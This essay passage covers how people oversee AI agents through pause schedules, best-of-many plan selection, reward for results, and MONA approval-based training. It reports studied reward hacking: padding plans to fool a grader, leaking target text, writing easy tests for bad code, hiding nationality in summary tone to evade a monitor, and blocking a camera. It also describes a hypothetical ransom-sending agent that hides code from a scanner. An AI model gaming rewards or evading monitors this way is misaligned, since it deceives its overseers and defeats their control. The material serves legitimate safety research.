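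Their model assigns a probability of success to each step and a time to each part of that routine, then works backwards from the last step to find the pauses that minimise the expected total time. Suppose an image edit takes 12 ten-second steps and the agent makes a mistake at step 2. If the user looks only at the end, the agent has to redo 11 steps, which takes 110 seconds. If the user looks after step 4, the agent has to redo three steps, which takes 30 seconds. But every pause takes time even when nothing is wrong, so the number of pauses should depend on how reliable the agent is. For a 16-step task, the expected time in the model is lowest with a pause after nearly every step if each step has a 70% chance of being right, and with a pause only at the end if each has a 99% chance.

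Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. The scheduled pauses reduced the average time per task by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 81% of the participants preferred them to a single check at the end. The saving was about 29% when the agent went wrong early and 2% when it went wrong in the middle. When it went wrong late, the pauses made the task 4.5% slower.

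Everyday use would probably save less, because every run in the comparison contained a mistake. In a run without one, the pauses only add time. At the success rates that Zhou and colleagues assumed for each step, about a third of runs would have no mistakes.

The model also assumes that people recognise a mistake when they pause, though participants in the first study failed to identify a mistake in five of the 40 runs. It counts only time, so a wrong purchase is treated as no worse than a wrong filter if both take equally long to redo. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could require a check before any high-stakes action, however reliable the agent seems. Letting users decide when to check might not work well either. Participants wanted fewer checks on the shopping task because it looked easy, but agents often failed at it.

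### Ending research projects early

Research funders can pause projects too, although most give out the money and wait. ARPA-E, a US Department of Energy agency that funds risky energy technology, is an exception. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), its programme directors meet each project team at least once a quarter and can change the budget, deadline or goals, or recommend ending the project.

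A funder that can stop a bad project after six months has less need to spot it in the proposal, so the agency relies less on its reviewers. If it had funded the proposals with the best review scores, it would have turned down 49% of the projects it chose. The National Academies' committee found no evidence that those projects did worse, though too few had finished for a proper statistical test.

Each quarter ARPA-E's directors rate every project green, yellow or red. Red means the project has missed a critical milestone and may not recover. Of the projects rated red in one quarter, 66% were still red in the next, 29% had moved to yellow and 5% to green. If ARPA-E had ended every project at its first red rating, it would have lost many that were about to improve. An agent's failed trial can be just as misleading if the user could fix the cause in a minute.

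In practice, ARPA-E rarely ended projects in its early years. Of the 440 completed projects that the committee's consultants analysed, only 25 had stopped early, while at least 45% had a milestone added or removed. Changing the goals is sensible when the team has learned something, but it can also keep a failing project going. In a later press article, reposted by the company Cadenza Innovation, former acting director Jennifer Gerbi gives a much higher figure, saying that typically about a third of projects are terminated. The practice may have changed, or Gerbi may have been counting differently.

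In *Building a Culture of Risk-Taking*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Gerbi explains why directors find it hard to stop a project. The project's leader may be one of the director's peers, or a past or future employer. Stopping is easier when the director can move the money to a more promising project. The user of an AI agent has no such relationship to protect and can stop a job with one click, so staged approval ought to work better for agents than for research teams.

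It's less clear how much early stopping improves results. *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) found that ARPA-E's staff responded more strongly to poor performance than to good. Projects that lost time or money were less likely to produce results in the short term than projects that ended up about the same size without a cut. The staff may have picked the right projects to cut, but losing part of a budget halfway through would also hurt a good project. Nobody has compared similar projects with and without this kind of management.

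### Choosing the best-looking of many plans

An agent can write 100 plans in minutes and show the user only the one with the highest score. That score will usually be too high, even if the scoring is unbiased, because the top plan out of 100 probably got a very lucky review.

The size of the effect depends on the reliability of the scores. If quality and error both follow a bell curve,

expected quality above average = reliability × score above average

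Suppose the plans' true quality averages 50 with a standard deviation of 5. One reviewer's scores have a reliability of 0.2, as in grant review, and the average of ten such reviewers' scores has a reliability of 0.71.

| Scored by | Best of 10: score | Best of 10: true quality | Best of 100: score | Best of 100: true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 67 | 53 | 78 | 56 |
| Ten reviewers | 59 | 56 | 65 | 61 |

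With one reviewer, going from ten plans to 100 raises the winner's score by 11 points but its quality by only about two. Choosing the top plan is still right, since it is better than average, but it would be a mistake to treat its score of 78 as evidence that it is safe to run. To correct for luck with the formula, the user would need to know the reliability and the average score of all the plans, including those the agent threw away. A trial avoids this problem because the luck that raised the plan's score doesn't improve its result in the trial.

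The problem is worse if the agent has learned to please the reviewer. Averaging more opinions cancels out random errors, but if every reviewer likes long lists of safeguards, an agent that adds them will still get a high average score.

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on approval of this kind in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. They took research goals from published papers and, for each goal, ten requirements that a good plan should meet. The model wrote plans, a frozen copy of it graded them against the requirements, and training rewarded the plans that met the most. Nobody carried the plans out. Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared the trained model's plans with the original model's on 100 goals.

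The experts preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time and expected them to produce better results 73% of the time. But they found the plans more feasible only 36% of the time, because they had more unnecessary steps and complexity. The experts' forecasts might be right, but reviewers in the Stanford experiments were much too optimistic about AI ideas.

Goel and colleagues could see the model starting to exploit its grader because they had a stronger model to compare the grader with. The grader's scores rose throughout training, but after about 120 steps the stronger model's scores stopped rising with them. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have led the weaker grader to score them too highly, so they used the version of the model from step 100. When the most capable models write the plans, a better grader may not exist.

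A careless grading scheme can make the reward even easier to earn. In *PaperGym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can score well by paraphrasing the question if the question and the grading criteria come from the same part of a paper. They therefore took the questions from each paper's goals and background, and the criteria from its methods and experiments, which reduced the leakage of criteria into questions to 3.7%, compared with 12% to 34% in existing datasets.

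### Rewarding results instead

An alternative to judging written plans is to carry them out and reward the ones that work. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a model's research ideas into code and runs the experiments automatically. The system can test dozens of ideas at once, so there is little need to predict which will succeed.

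One task was to train a small language model to solve mathematics problems. Over ten rounds, the system kept the ideas that had worked and used them to generate new ones. Accuracy rose from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment. The other task was to train a language model as fast as possible. The system reduced the time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best human solution took 2.1 minutes.

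Si and colleagues also used the results to train the model that proposed the ideas. Its average idea improved but its best idea didn't, because the model converged on a few simple ideas that reliably ran. This is a drawback for research, where one excellent idea is more useful than many adequate ones.

Rewarding results also encourages reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designer wouldn't want. While Si and colleagues were developing the speed task, the AI-written changes several times gave the language model access to the text it was meant to predict, which improves the score without improving the model. The researchers noticed and rewrote the test to prevent this.

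### Training on approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps, such as disabling a check first and exploiting its absence later. Their method is called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose each step so as to maximise

reward now + expected rewards from all later steps

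The agent can therefore learn to take a step that looks pointless or harmful if it leads to a large reward later. Under MONA, the agent learns to maximise

reward now + overseer's approval of this step

The overseer is the person or system that supervises the agent's training. Approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful a step will be for the rest of the task, made without seeing what happens next. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks worthwhile to the overseer in advance. It earns no reward for disabling the check unless the overseer approves of disabling it.

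The Google DeepMind researchers tested this in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and earned reward when the program passed the tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, and then bad code that passed them. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on proper tests that it never saw.

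In the second setting, a model summarised a loan application and then decided from the summary whether to accept it. The model wasn't supposed to use the applicant's nationality, but the researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to convey it through the tone of its summary. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and used the tone to decide. The MONA model didn't do this, and its decisions were about as accurate as they could be without knowing the nationality.

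The third setting was a small grid where an agent had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. The ordinary agent pushed a box in front of the camera and then collected the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, using the original team's released data, that one version of the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of runs. The MONA agent never cheated and did the job properly in 99.9% of runs.

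### What the overseer has to foresee

MONA's main attraction is that it works even if the overseer doesn't recognise cheating. In the programming task, approval depended only on whether the tests were valid and correct, not on whether they were too easy. But the overseer does need to recognise useful steps, and plenty of evidence shows that people and models are poor at judging plans in advance.

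The experiments don't show how good the overseer's foresight has to be in realistic work. The two language-model tasks had only two steps each, and in the loan task the monitor's penalty seems to have had little effect: when the researchers once accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, the ordinary model still hid the information in its tone. Only the grid experiment varied the quality of foresight, and more errors in the approval made the short-sighted agent less likely to finish the task. Letting the agent plan several steps ahead restored its performance, but letting it plan too far ahead brought back the cheating.

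Heath's own experiment suggests that this could make the agent much worse at its job. He replaced the perfect overseer in the grid with a simple model that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour from examples. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the job properly only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence against MONA, because Heath trained the agent for 1,536 steps, while the original team used about a million. It is also weak evidence that a learned overseer is safe, because an agent that can barely push a box is unlikely to be able to block a camera.

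Showing the overseer results might improve its judgment, but it can also bring back this kind of cheating. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what a frozen copy of the decision-making model did with each summary. The agent went back to hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the frozen copy responded to that signal. So approval protects against such cheating only if it depends on what the overseer expects to happen, which means accepting the overseer's mistakes.

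Critics of training on approval can point to Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have refused to reward it, so an agent trained on approval might never have learned it. If reviewers are as bad at spotting exceptional work as the evidence from books and journals suggests, training on approval could remove many of the best ideas.

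But most jobs, unlike Go, have no perfect measure of success. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for making money and discovers it can send ransom emails. If the company punishes it whenever a scanner finds malicious code, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. An agent trained with MONA would gain nothing from compressing the code unless the overseer thought that was a good idea.

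The choice therefore depends on whether the overseer's forecast or the recorded result is the worse measure. Rewarding results makes more sense when they are hard to fake and a failure does little damage, as in a board game or a speed test with a secure timer. Farquhar and colleagues propose MONA for future agents whose strategies people can't follow. They don't recommend it for today's systems, because they think developers can still detect and fix most reward hacking.

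MONA also does nothing to prevent cheating within a single step. In Goel and colleagues' study, the model wrote each plan in one go and received one grade, so the padding that may have fooled the grader needed no scheme across several steps. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, which may be difficult when the step is a whole research plan.

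### When the trial is the danger

Some plans have no safe trial. An agent can't safely test a message by emailing it to a few customers, because if the message is a mistake, those customers will already have read it. Goel and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, where learning by trial and error could hurt patients. A simulation partly helps, but it leaves out details, and one of them may be what makes the plan dangerous.

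Prior review is then the only protection before the harm occurs. Reviewers can make better use of it by checking whether the plan includes a payment, a deletion or a message to someone outside the company. This is often visible in the text, while the plan's success is hard to predict. Reviewers can then ask for a backup, a spending limit, or that the agent only draft the message and a person send it. These safeguards often let the agent safely try a plan that would otherwise be too dangerous.

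If the dangerous step has to stay, the standard of review must be very high. Suppose again that 20% of plans are bad, and that a failure would do 99 times as much harm as a success would do good, so no more than 1% of approved plans can be bad. A reviewer who approves 90% of good plans would have to reject more than 96% of the bad ones. The better reviewer in the earlier example rejects 60%. If four such reviewers made independent mistakes, requiring all four to approve a plan would just meet the standard, but would also reject about a third of the good plans. People who read the same text tend to miss the same things, so in practice four might not be enough.

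Experts forecasting natural-science experiments could tell fairly well which results were predictable. If reviewers of dangerous plans can do the same, a funder or company should ask them for both a verdict and how predictable the outcome is, and treat "I can't tell" as a reason to refuse approval.
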